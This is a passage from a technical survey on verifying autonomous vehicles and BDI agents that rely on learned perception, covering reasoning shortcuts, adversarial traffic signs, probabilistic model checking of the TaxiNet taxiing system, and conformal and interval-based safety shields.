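and adjust the network until the resulting decisions match the drivers'. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use this case to show what can go wrong. If the network reports `red_light` for every pedestrian and `person` for every red light, the rule still gives the correct decision every time, because "person or red light" means the same as "red light or person". More data will not help, even if it is free of errors and covers every combination of lights and pedestrians. The rule maps several combinations of concepts to the same decision, so the decision alone cannot reveal which combination the network should have produced.

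The mistake becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency:

```
+red_light : not emergency <- brake.
+red_light : emergency     <- proceed.
+person    : true          <- brake.
```

In an emergency, a pedestrian now produces the belief `red_light`, and the ambulance drives on. The ambulance still provably brakes whenever it believes `person`, but that belief no longer indicates that a person is there. The agent's explanations are also misleading, since it would cite a red light as its reason for stopping for a pedestrian.

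Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) give a small example in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. A network has to learn which of four kinds of image shows 0, 1, 2 and 3, using each digit once. Its only two rules are that the first and fourth kinds add up to 3 and that the second and third do too. The first kind can be any of the four digits, which determines the fourth. The second kind can then be either of the two remaining digits, which determines the third. So 4 × 2 = 8 assignments satisfy the rules, and seven of them are wrong. Labelling the second kind as 1 leaves two assignments, and also labelling the first as 0 leaves only the correct one.

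They then examined two driving tasks, each with 21 concepts, and stopped counting after finding 10,000 assignments that satisfied the rules. They used only a few artificial examples to represent each task, so a full training set might exclude many of these assignments. Their repair method removed the ambiguity in one task only after adding 21 constraints, as many as there were concepts, and failed on the other task.

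*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes another kind of shortcut, in which a network satisfies the rule "if P, then Q" by always predicting that P is false. For example, a detector trained mainly to obey the rule "if a person is ahead, do not accelerate" can comply perfectly by never reporting a person.

A few direct labels can greatly improve concept recognition. *Right for the Right Reasons*, a 2025 paper on avoiding reasoning shortcuts, reports that a new network design given one labelled example of each concept raised the F1 score for recognising concepts, which penalises both missed concepts and false reports, from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on a task with geometric patterns. A confusion matrix would also expose the swap between pedestrians and red lights, but only if someone had labelled the two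 separately in the test images. A detector trained on labelled pedestrians avoids this fault, although it can still make all the other errors described above.

### Deliberately altered scenes

An attacker can search for an input that causes an error. Researchers have done this with traffic signs, altering their appearance so that recognition software misreads them. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a success rate of close to 80% with printed signs. However, the attackers knew the internal workings of the research model they tested, and the signs were printed on A4 paper, making them much smaller than real ones.

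*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested cars already on the market. The researchers drove vehicles from two leading brands past altered signs, ten times per scenario, and the attack succeeded in 97% of runs overall. The cars' displays showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing. The trial was small and took place on a sunny afternoon, and the researchers counted a run as successful if the car recognised the false sign, whether or not it would have acted on it. In a BDI agent, however, recognition is enough to create the false belief. A plan for obeying speed limits could then slow the vehicle to walking pace on a fast road.

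If a detector misreads one sign in a thousand on a typical journey, that error rate cannot be used to predict how often it will misread a sign designed to fool it. The errors in such attacks also repeat across frames, as the 97% success rate shows, so a rule that waits for several matching frames gives little protection.

### Beliefs from language models

A language model can supply beliefs as text, and a vision-language model can do so from an image. Agiollo and Omicini point out that many recent language-model agents already keep a written description of their surroundings, much like a BDI agent's belief base. The LEAP robot described earlier also takes its beliefs from a language model.

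A detector whose fixed list of labels lacks "mattress" cannot report one on the road, but a vision-language model may describe it even if nobody planned for mattresses. The description is useful only if a plan responds to it. A plan triggered by `obstacle_ahead` will not respond to "a mattress is lying across the lane" until some component translates the sentence into that percept. If the sentence is "someone may be crouching behind the parked van", the translator must output `person_ahead`, `~person_ahead` or no percept at all. All three lose the uncertainty expressed by "may", and either of the last two could let the vehicle drive on.

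Free text also makes the agent harder to verify with AJPF, because nobody can list in advance every sentence that a language model might produce. Developers can make verification possible again by restricting the model to a fixed list of statements, but this brings back the problem of missing words.

A vision-language model can describe an object that is not in the image, or put a real one in the wrong place, in sentences as clear and grammatical as its correct descriptions, so fluent text does not show that a belief is true. The model's stated certainty is also generated text, and developers need to test it against labelled images just as they would a detector's score. The model's check of its own description is weak evidence, because whatever led it to overlook a pedestrian the first time may do so again.

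## Calculating the risk that perception errors leave in the whole system

Engineers can replace the perception assumption, that every person ahead produces the belief `person_ahead`, with a probability measured in tests. For a detector that misses 2% of people, it becomes

P(B person_ahead | person) = 0.98,

where the bar means "given that".

### The risk over 200 crossings

Suppose there is a person at 10% of the crossings a vehicle approaches, and the detector misses 2% of these people. The learned controller, now acting without the filter, fails to stop for half of those missed. The agent always brakes when it believes someone is there, and the brakes always work. The probability that the vehicle fails to stop for someone at any one crossing is then

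0.10 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. The probability that this happens at least once in 200 crossings is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

The 2% has to be the share of people the detector misses throughout the approach. A per-frame miss rate would also count brief lapses, which an agent can handle by keeping its intention to brake.

The 0.50 is harder to measure because it describes how the controller behaves when the detector has failed. Suppose that in separate tests the detector misses 2% of people and the controller, on its own, fails to stop for 2% of people. If these failures were independent, the controller would fail to stop for only 2% of the people the detector missed. But a person in dark clothes at dusk is hard for both networks to recognise, and if the controller and the filter use the same faulty perception, they may always fail together.

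| How often the controller fails when the detector has missed someone | Risk per crossing | Risk over 200 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent failures) | 0.004% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 18% |
| 100% (shared perception) | 0.2% | 33% |

Testing the detector and the controller separately could give a failure rate of 2% for each in all three rows. To tell the rows apart, testers have to run both on the same scenes and count how often both fail. Engineers call a weakness shared by both components a common cause of failure. A filter that uses the controller's perception can still overrule a bad decision, but it misses the same people the controller misses.

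A safety monitor can easily end up sharing the controller's perception by accident. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) includes a monitor for a taxiing aircraft that reads the same estimates of position and heading as the controller. Mitra and colleagues explain that such a monitor has to use estimates because the true state isn't available at runtime. The monitor could get its estimates from a second sensor, but fog may cause a camera and a laser scanner to fail together.

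Engineers can also run the calculation backwards. If the controller still fails half the time, the detector must miss no more than about 1 person in 1,000 to keep the risk over 200 crossings below 1%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent test scenes with no misses. Mitra and colleagues describe PACTI, a tool that derives perception requirements in this way from a requirement on the whole system.

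### Turning a confusion matrix into a Markov chain

The crossing calculation treats each approach as a single event, but in many systems one error changes the situation in which the next occurs. For example, an aircraft that steers left because of a misread image is closer to the left edge of the taxiway when the next image arrives.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed this problem for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle from a camera image. They divided the distance into five bands and the heading into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, and counted its answers in a confusion matrix for each quantity. The matrix for heading is shown below.

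| True heading | Reported as straight | Reported as left | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Dividing each count by its row total gives α(s, ŝ), the estimated probability that TaxiNet reports state ŝ when the true state is s. These probabilities stand in for the camera and the network. The other two parts of the model are the controller's rule g, which turns a report into an action, and the dynamics f, which give the next state after that action. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is then

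P(s′ | s) = Σ α(s, ŝ) · [f(s, g(ŝ)) = s′],

where the sum runs over all possible reports, and the square bracket equals 1 if the report leads to s′ and 0 if it does not. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can compute the probability that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

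Even over a single step, the risk depends on the whole loop. An aircraft in the band furthest to the right, pointing right, has to turn left at once. The published probabilities give it a 20% chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far in the next step, compared with only 1.6% for an aircraft furthest to the left and pointing left. Yet TaxiNet identifies the outer band correctly less often on the left (25% of images) than on the right (36%). Mistaking "far left" for "left" does no harm, because the controller responds to both in the same way. The aircraft on the left is safer because TaxiNet is much better at recognising a left heading than a right one.

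PRISM analysed 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, because the size of the chain depends on the number of bands, not the size of the network. Engineers can also use such models to design a controller. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey, describes a framework that accounts for perception errors when computing controllers for mobile robots and for a system that checks whether a driver is paying attention.

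Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a guard that rejects an image when TaxiNet's internal activity matches a pattern linked to errors. It rejected 17.9% of the images, heading accuracy on the rest rose from 70% to 76%, and the calculated risk fell. After a rejection the system takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. In the model, rejections are independent, so the probability of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, about 3 in 100 million. But a second photograph of the same tarmac in the same light is likely to be rejected for the same reason, so aborts could be far more common.

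The chain also assumes that perception errors are independent of one another once the state is fixed. A detector that never recognises a particular pedestrian breaks this assumption. To model such a detector, an engineer has to add "this person is undetectable" to the state, with its own probability.

### Rare states and changed conditions

TaxiNet's overall accuracy for position was 62%. Only 398 of the 11,108 images came from the far-left band, so misclassifying all of them would have lowered the overall figure by less than one percentage point. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the network's better performance near the centre line to training images that mostly showed aircraft there. It was trained on fewer images from near the edge, where the aircraft has less room for error.

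One remedy is to measure accuracy separately for each condition in which it is likely to differ. Mitra and colleagues describe an analysis of a car approaching a pedestrian that uses different confusion matrices for different distances. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) similarly uses error bounds that vary with the state. But dividing the data leaves fewer images for each case. If a detector finds the person in all 100 test images of someone lying on a crossing, it could still miss as many as 3% of such people.

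Accuracy also changes with the surroundings. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network's accuracy for heading was 91% on bright images and 54% on dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the network gave the correct answer for 499 dark images but reported a left heading for 621.

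They built a separate Markov chain for each kind of light and defined a scenario as a fixed number of steps in one of them. For each scenario, they computed a table that gives, for every starting state, the probability of failure and the probability of ending in each other state. Multiplying these tables gives the risk of a sequence of scenarios without running the model checker again. The following figures are for two scenarios of 20 steps each and show the worst case among starts in which the aircraft is at least 90% likely to be on the centre line and pointing straight.

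| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| one matrix for all images | 30.7% |

The last row gives the risk an engineer would calculate without separating the images by lighting. It overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and greatly understates the risk in the dark, because the calculation treats the light as random at every step. In reality, darkness persists from one step to the next, so the errors it causes persist too.

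Watson and colleagues also give a bound for journeys whose conditions nobody can predict. If each scenario carries a risk of at most ε, and leaves a surviving aircraft in a position from which this is still true of the next one, then k scenarios carry a risk of at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they proved this with ε = 0.306, which allows a risk of up to 84% after five scenarios. They advise taking such high probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are much simpler than the real systems, and they consider the trends more informative. In a second study of a simulated racing car, the worst-case risk was 34% over four left turns but 7% over four right turns, so a designer would know to work on the left turns.

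None of these methods can assign a probability to a deliberate attack, since error rates measured on ordinary scenes do not apply to scenes designed to fool the network. Engineers could build a separate matrix for altered road signs, but they cannot use labelled images to estimate how often a vehicle will encounter such signs.

### Probabilistic checks of BDI agents

For a BDI agent, the plan library replaces the controller's rule. The states of the chain must also include the agent's beliefs and the progress of its plans, because both carry over from one reasoning cycle to the next. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018) proved in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* that LISA, a simplified relative of Jason, can be modelled this way. If the programmer supplies probability distributions for the percepts and the outcomes of actions, the agent is a Markov chain when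 no condition can trigger more than one plan, and a Markov decision process otherwise. For a Markov decision process, PRISM can compute the highest and lowest risk over all the ways of choosing between plans.

A confusion matrix could supply the percept probabilities. However, in LISA's notation these probabilities depend on the agent's other beliefs, so the programmer would also have to represent whether a person is really there. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) lists other ways to apply probabilistic model checkers to BDI programs, including a translation from AJPF to PRISM.

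Al-Nuaimi and colleagues used a LISA agent in their car-park vehicle. Before operation, the model checker MCMAS tested whether the agent's rules could ever make a statement both true and false, and whether its reasoning always settled on an answer. MCMAS covered about a million reachable states in 0.04 seconds. During operation, the agent built a small probabilistic model of each moving road user it had detected and passed it to PRISM. In one example, a pedestrian kept to the same path with probability 0.6, changed path with probability 0.3 and stopped with probability 0.1. PRISM calculated a maximum collision probability of 0.252 for the pedestrian in 36 milliseconds and 0.003 for an approaching car in 19 milliseconds.

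These probabilities describe what road users may do, and Al-Nuaimi and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities may not match real behaviour. They do not cover perception errors. If the cameras and laser scanner miss a pedestrian, the agent builds no model of that person, so the calculated risk of hitting them is zero.

A more recent paper, *Quantitative Operational Monitoring for BDI Agents* (Farrell, Ferrando and Xu, 2025), proposes updating the probabilities as the agent runs. Before deployment, the method builds a Markov chain of everything the agent might do. A monitor then reads the running agent's logs and updates the chain to match the events it observes, which avoids rebuilding the chain, the slowest step. An operator could ask, for instance, how likely the agent is to finish its task now that it has selected plan A, and step in before a failure. The short paper gives no numerical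 results, and its example of uncertainty is an action that the hardware carries out imprecisely. Perception errors could be added to the same chain, but a log that records only beliefs would not show when one had occurred.

### Models that are wrong by an unknown amount

Michael Fisher, who helped develop the verification of BDI agents with AJPF, objects to relying on such calculations. In a 2021 talk, he argued that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, often very wrong, and that "we don't know how wrong". Small errors in the model can have huge effects when a complex learned controller responds to them, so the evidence is weak. He recommends proving the agent's decisions, testing or monitoring the controllers, and trying the whole system in practice.

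The crossing example supports him. The 18% depends on three inputs, and changing the least certain one alone moved the result from 0.8% to 33%. But a proof of the agent's decisions gives no figure for missed pedestrians, and practical tests rarely include enough dangerous situations to provide one. Comparisons are also more robust than the figures. TaxiNet's risk in the dark was 18 times its risk in bright light, and moderate errors in the model would not reverse that ranking.

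The model can represent part of the uncertainty as intervals. Suppose the 2% miss rate comes from 20 misses among 1,000 people. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%, so the risk over 200 crossings is between roughly 11% and 27%. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed intervals for the taxiing aircraft, but could not get beyond four steps within two hours. They also had to leave out errors that never occurred in the test images, such as reporting a left heading as right. An error absent from 2,101 images could still have a probability of about 0.1%.

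Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, put an interval on every perception probability and let the model checker choose the worst value within each. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities with confidence 1 − α, and the lowest calculated chance of success is 1 − β, the guarantee has two layers:

P(P(success) ≥ 1 − β) ≥ 1 − α.

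The outer probability accounts for test data that are unrepresentative by chance, and the inner one for what may go wrong on a journey. The next step is to collect labelled data where the system will operate and calculate the probability that the error rates there lie within the original intervals.

They first tried this on a simulated agent that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. With 95% confidence in the data, the guaranteed chance of success was between 69% and 84% for ten different starting points. The guarantees were cautious. In a later test where the guaranteed chance was only 58%, the agent reached the target in all 1,000 runs in each of four unchanged environments. The guarantee also depended heavily on the size of the squares into which they divided the map. In one comparison, halving the squares' sides raised the guaranteed chance from 3.6% to 99.98%.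 In a second study, a network estimated a car's position on a hillside from noisy images. They could guarantee a 99.9% chance of reaching the top, but for starting points where the car was already near the top and moving fast.

The check on new surroundings gave a confidence of 65% to 78% in the four unchanged environments and zero in ten altered ones, where the agent succeeded in 3% to 50% of runs. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller changes because they could not determine whether these fell outside the model, so the result shows only that the method detects large changes. Their theorem covers the minimum confidence over all states, but they used the median because states with little data made the minimum too low to be useful. The median can stay high when the model is wrong about nearly half of the states, and these might include an occupied crossing.

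Intervals therefore resolve Fisher's objection for sampled error rates, but they do not help with anything missing from the model. If no state represents a fallen tree, the calculated probability of hitting one is zero, however wide the intervals are.

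## Selecting plans when perception returns several possible states

A perception system can report several possible states instead of one, and a runtime filter can then permit an action only if it is safe in all of them. For example, if a dark shape at the crossing could be a pedestrian or a shadow, the filter permits braking but not accelerating.

For a BDI agent, the equivalent is to select a plan only if its context holds in all of those states. This rule is an inference, because the experiments described below tested shields, not BDI agents. The rule suits an agent that must give permission before the vehicle accelerates. The plan that gives permission requires `~person_ahead`, which is false in one of the two possible states, so the agent withholds permission. The same rule would be dangerous for an agent that overrides the controller. Its braking plan requires `person_ahead`, which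 is false in the other state, so the agent would select no plan and the controller would drive on. A plan that takes a precaution should therefore apply if its context holds in at least one possible state.

### BDI languages with uncertain beliefs

A programmer can already write both kinds of condition in an extension of Jason built by Vezina and Esfandiari (2022), in *Epistemic Reasoning in Jason*. The programmer lists the values that each statement could take and the rules that connect them. From these, the extension generates every consistent combination, known as a possible world. Each new percept removes the worlds in which it is false. A statement in a plan context then holds only if it is true in all the remaining worlds, while `possible(...)` holds if the statement is true in at least one. For the crossing, the first plan below would suit the permitting agent and the second the overriding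 agent:

```
+!propose(accelerate) : near_crossing & ~person_ahead          <- pass_on(accelerate).
+!frame(F)            : near_crossing & possible(person_ahead) <- brake.
```

In Vezina and Esfandiari's example, an agent has a map of a small grid but does not know its position on it. It perceives an obstacle below it and free cells on the other three sides, which fits only two positions. The shortest route to its target starts to the left from one position and to the right from the other. Their plan moves the agent in either possible direction. That risk is reasonable when a wrong turn wastes one step, but a plan to accelerate should never rely on `possible(...)`.

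Default negation is still easy to misuse in this language, because `not person_ahead` succeeds even when a person is possible. The extension also checks each statement separately. If the two possible states are "person" and "cyclist", the context `person_ahead | cyclist_ahead` is true in both, but it fails because neither statement is certain by itself.

A more serious limitation for learned perception is that the extension assumes every percept is true. If a detector wrongly issues `~person_ahead`, the extension removes every world that contains the pedestrian. An unreliable detector would have to issue less specific percepts. For example, a detector that can rule out a cyclist but cannot distinguish a person from an empty road could issue only `~cyclist_ahead`, which leaves the other two possibilities open.

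Speed may also be a problem. With 2,500 possible positions, an update took 75 milliseconds and a query took 16. This was fast enough for the programming contest Vezina and Esfandiari had in mind, which allows four seconds per move, but too slow for a filter that makes 20 decisions a second.

Sets of states also make model checking harder. The cruise-control agent's four percepts have 16 combinations, which form 65,535 different non-empty sets. Recording only whether each percept is true, false or unknown reduces this number to 81, but the agent can then no longer record relations between percepts, such as "either a person or a cyclist".

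Other BDI languages attach numbers to beliefs. *Managing Different Sources of Uncertainty in a BDI Framework*, by Bauters, McAreavey and colleagues, lets an agent hold some beliefs as probabilities and others as degrees of possibility, a scale for incomplete information. In the probabilistic version, an agent believes a condition if it is more likely than its negation. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.45 to a person being ahead would therefore believe that the road is clear. The agent may also believe two conditions separately but not together, since two independent conditions with a probability of 0.7 each have a joint probability of only 0.49. In the fast version, a new probability replaces the old one, so ten confident sightings of a pedestrian have no effect once the next frame gives a probability of 0.4.

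*A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (2016) describes another language, AgentSpeak+, in which a plan can call a probabilistic planner at any step where the programmer could not decide in advance what to do. In all these languages, someone still has to supply the possible states or the probabilities. Research on shields has concentrated on how to supply them.

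### Keeping track of what is possible

The most cautious shields use no probabilities at all. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, describe how such a shield maintains a set B of the states the system could be in. After the system takes action a and perception reports z, the new set is

B′ = {s′ : action a can lead from some state in B to s′, and s′ can produce the report z}.

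The shield permits an action only if the system will still be able to avoid every unsafe state, whatever perception reports next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) presents an earlier shield of this kind. According to the paper, every controller that obeys the shield satisfies the safety requirement. This guarantee is absolute, not probabilistic, but it depends on a model that includes every possible transition and report.

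The number of possible sets of states doubles with each additional state, so 50 states give more than 10¹⁵ sets. Carr and colleagues therefore divide the model into parts and compute a smaller shield for each, which let them handle environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could.

Learned perception causes a different difficulty, because the shield can make progress only if reports rule states out, and a neural network's reports rule out very little. If a detector misses even one person in a million, a person remains possible after every report of an empty road, so the vehicle never gets past the crossing. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tried the 2022 shield on the TaxiNet taxiing task. They found no set of states from which it could guarantee safety, and 91% of runs ended in a stuck state. They point out that the shield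 treats a state with a probability of 0.49 the same as one with a probability of 0.0001.

### How conformal prediction builds a set of states

Conformal prediction leaves out the unlikely states and controls how often this is a mistake. It turns a classifier's scores into a prediction set, which contains the true label with a probability that the user chooses, such as 95%. The method does not change the network, but it requires labelled images that the network was not trained on. A common version works like this:

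1. Run the network on the labelled images, say 99 of them. For each one, take the probability p that the network gave to the true label and record 1 − p, which is high when the network did badly.
2. Sort the 99 values from lowest to highest and take the 95th as the cut-off. For n images and a permitted error rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose the value there is 0.9.
3. For a new image, include every label for which 1 − p is at most 0.9. In other words, include every label with a probability of at least 0.1.

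Suppose the network assigns a new image probabilities of 70% for an empty road, 25% for a person and 5% for a cyclist. The prediction set is then {empty, person}. A filter that used only the network's best guess would treat the road as clear.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its value of 1 − p is equally likely to occupy any position in the ranking of all 100. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set includes the true label. This guarantee holds for any network, though a poor one produces larger sets. It depends on the 100 images being exchangeable, which means that any order of them was equally likely.

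The 95% guarantee is an average over all images. If people appear in only 5% of them, the sets could omit every person and still satisfy the guarantee. An engineer can prevent this by calibrating separately on images of people, but must then collect enough labelled images for every class that matters.

### A shield that uses prediction sets

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) combined prediction sets with an ordinary shield. Their simulated taxiing task used a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They divided distance and heading into bands, as in the earlier TaxiNet study.

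They first used PRISM to compute a shield as though perception were perfect. It allows an action if the risk of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within five steps is at most λ. At runtime the network returns a prediction set C, and the filter permits only the actions that the shield allows in every state in C:

permitted(C) = ⋂ allowed(s), taken over all states s in C.

Suppose the robot must turn right if it is at the far left of the taxiway and must turn left if it is at the far right. If the prediction set contains both positions, no action satisfies both requirements and the robot is in a stuck state.

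Scarbro and colleagues proved that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.01 and 20 steps, this gives 18%. But the proof covers only a robot with perfect perception that starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, so it does not apply to the system with the neural network.

For imperfect perception, they would like to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, a permitted action carries a risk of at most λ, optimistically assuming that perception is perfect from then on. They leave this unproved because the filter changes which states the robot visits. The calibration images come from a robot without the filter. Once the filter blocks actions, the robot may spend more time near the edge of the taxiway, where the network could be less accurate. The new images are then no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and the sets of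 possible states may leave out the true state more often than α allows.

One remedy they suggest is to collect new images with the filter running, recalibrate, and repeat. Each recalibration also changes the filter, and therefore which states the robot visits. They leave for later work whether repeating the procedure would establish the guarantee.

They analysed the complete system with PRISM, using a table of how often each true state led to each prediction set. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.5% made the robot less likely to fail but more likely to get stuck, because the prediction sets grew and fewer actions were permitted in every state in a set. At 95% the robot rarely got stuck. It was more likely to complete its run at that level than a robot whose shield used the network's best guess, but less likely at the higher levels.

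### Putting intervals on the error rates

Scarbro and Mangal's filter uses both the probability of each state and the history of images, whereas a prediction set gives equal weight to all its members and the conformal shield ignores earlier images. The filter is a method for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which a controller receives reports about the state but never sees the state itself. It keeps a probability for every state and updates them all after each report. The POMDP literature calls these probabilities a "belief", which is different from a BDI agent's belief that a statement is true.

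To update the probabilities, the filter needs to know how often each state produces each report. Scarbro and Mangal estimate these rates from a confusion matrix and put a confidence interval around each one. With 16 states and 16 possible reports, there are 256 rates. To be 95% confident that all 256 intervals contain the true rates, they would have to compute each interval at about 99.98% confidence, which makes the intervals wider.

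Because the rates are uncertain, many different lists of probabilities are consistent with the same reports. The filter therefore stores a lowest and a highest probability for each state. At each step, it does the following:

1. It works out where the last action could have taken the system, using a model of the system's motion.
2. It weights each state by the probability that this state would produce the latest report, allowing for every value in the interval, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
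3. It records the new lowest and highest probability of each state.
4. For each action, it finds the lowest probability, over all the lists within these limits, that the system is in a state where the action is safe. It permits the action if this probability is at least β, a threshold that the user sets.

The stored limits may include some lists that no combination of error rates could produce. This can make the filter block a safe action, but it cannot make the filter permit an action that fails the test.

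Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with two states that do not change. In terms of the crossing, let state 1 be an empty road and state 2 a road with a person on it, and suppose the filter currently gives state 1 a probability b between 0.4 and 0.6. Perception now reports "empty". According to the intervals, an empty road produces this report with a probability w₁ between 0.65 and 0.95, and produces the other report with a probability between 0.10 and 0.30. Since the two must add up to 1, w₁ can only lie between 0.7 and 0.9. In the same way, the probability w₂ of a false "empty" report when a person is there lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The new probability of an empty road is

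b′ = b·w₁ / (b·w₁ + (1 − b)·w₂).

The lowest value comes from b = 0.4, w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 0.4:

0.28 / (0.28 + 0.24) ≈ 0.538.

The highest comes from b = 0.6, w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.2:

0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08) ≈ 0.871.

If accelerating is safe only on an empty road, a filter with β = 0.6 blocks it, because 0.538 is below 0.6. A filter that used the midpoint of every range would calculate 0.727 and let the vehicle accelerate.

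Further reports of an empty road raise the lower limit to 0.67, 0.78, 0.86, 0.92 and then just over 0.95. With β = 0.95, the vehicle may therefore accelerate after six such reports in a row, which take 0.3 seconds at 20 frames a second. The calculation treats each report as independent evidence, so the worst-case test does not protect a pedestrian whom the detector never recognises.

### Failing and getting stuck

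Scarbro and Mangal tested their filter in simulation on four benchmarks. In each, a controller trained by reinforcement learning proposed the actions, and a random permitted action replaced any that the filter blocked. A run could fail, get stuck because the filter permitted nothing, or finish safely. They ran each filter 200 times at each of several thresholds and picked the threshold with the fewest failures. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed, followed by the percentage that got stuck.

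| Benchmark | States / reports | Interval filter | Single probability estimate | Latest report only | Possible states only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet: follow the centre line | 16 / 16 | 25.5 / 21.5 | 35.5 / 15.5 | 8.5 / 91.5 | 9 / 91 |
| Obstacle: cross a grid without hitting anything | 50 / 3 | 5.5 / 80.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1 / 99 | 1 / 99 |
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 82 / 82 | too slow | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 |
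| Refuel: cross a grid without running out of fuel | 344 / 29 | too slow | 0 / 84 | 0 / 97.5 | too large |

In CartPole, a single report almost identifies the state, so the choice of filter hardly matters. In Obstacle, three distinct reports cover 50 states, so a filter that uses only the latest report blocks nearly everything. A filter that also uses earlier reports can do somewhat better. TaxiNet has as many reports as states, but its network is wrong so often that one report still leaves several positions plausible.

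On TaxiNet, the interval filter's failure rate was ten percentage points lower than the single-estimate filter's, but it also stopped some runs that would have finished safely. When both filters used a threshold of 0.90, the interval filter had 21 fewer failures in 200 runs, but 41 more runs got stuck and 20 fewer finished safely. The advantage was smaller in a further set of TaxiNet trials, in which Scarbro and Mangal varied the width of the intervals and chose error rates to cause as many failures as possible. The lowest failure rates in these trials were 27% for the interval filter and 29.5% for the single-estimate filter. The interval filter got stuck in 19.5% of those runs and the single-estimate filter in 0.5%.

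The interval filter is also slow, taking 83 milliseconds for one TaxiNet decision on a server processor, compared with about a hundredth of a millisecond for the single estimate. A faster version that tracks a sample of the possible lists took 21 milliseconds and did nearly as well on TaxiNet, with 26.5% of runs failing and 26.5% stuck. It has no guarantee, because the sample may miss the worst case, and it got stuck in every run on Refuel.

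Scarbro and Mangal compared their filter with the conformal shield separately, using perception data from the 2025 robot simulation, so these figures differ from the TaxiNet results above.

| Filter and setting | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| conformal, 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| conformal, 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| interval, β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
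| single estimate, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

At high confidence, the conformal shield fails least often because it stops almost every run. At 95% confidence, it never gets stuck, but three in four runs fail. The comparison favours filters with memory, since the conformal shield evaluates each image separately. The simulation assumed that conditions stayed the same, so it doesn't show how either method would perform if they changed.

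### Why the proven bound is so low

For their interval filter, Scarbro and Mangal proved that the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least

(βγ)^H,

where γ is the lowest probability that an action allowed by the original shield keeps the system within a chosen set of safe states. The bound holds with the confidence level used for the intervals, and it assumes that the system starts safe and always takes a permitted action. In all four benchmarks γ = 1. With β = 0.95 and H = 20, the bound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

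In the TaxiNet simulation, 66% of runs at this setting avoided failure. On Obstacle, the bound was 28% for 25 steps, and 94% of runs avoided failure. The bound is lower because it assumes that every action has a 5% chance of being unsafe, the most the filter permits, and that every unsafe action ends the run. In practice, many actions are safe in all the likely states, and a vehicle can often recover from an unsafe one.

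The measured figures should also be read with caution because they count stuck runs as having avoided failure, and only 39.5% of the TaxiNet runs at this setting finished. The simulation generated perception errors from the same model that the filter uses, so it could not show what happens when a detector repeats the same mistake in consecutive frames.

For a road vehicle making 20 decisions a second, the bound shrinks quickly. Over ten seconds, or 200 decisions, a threshold of 0.95 guarantees only a 0.004% chance of staying safe. To guarantee 99% over the same period, the filter would need a threshold of about 0.99995, and few detectors could supply strong enough evidence for it to permit anything.

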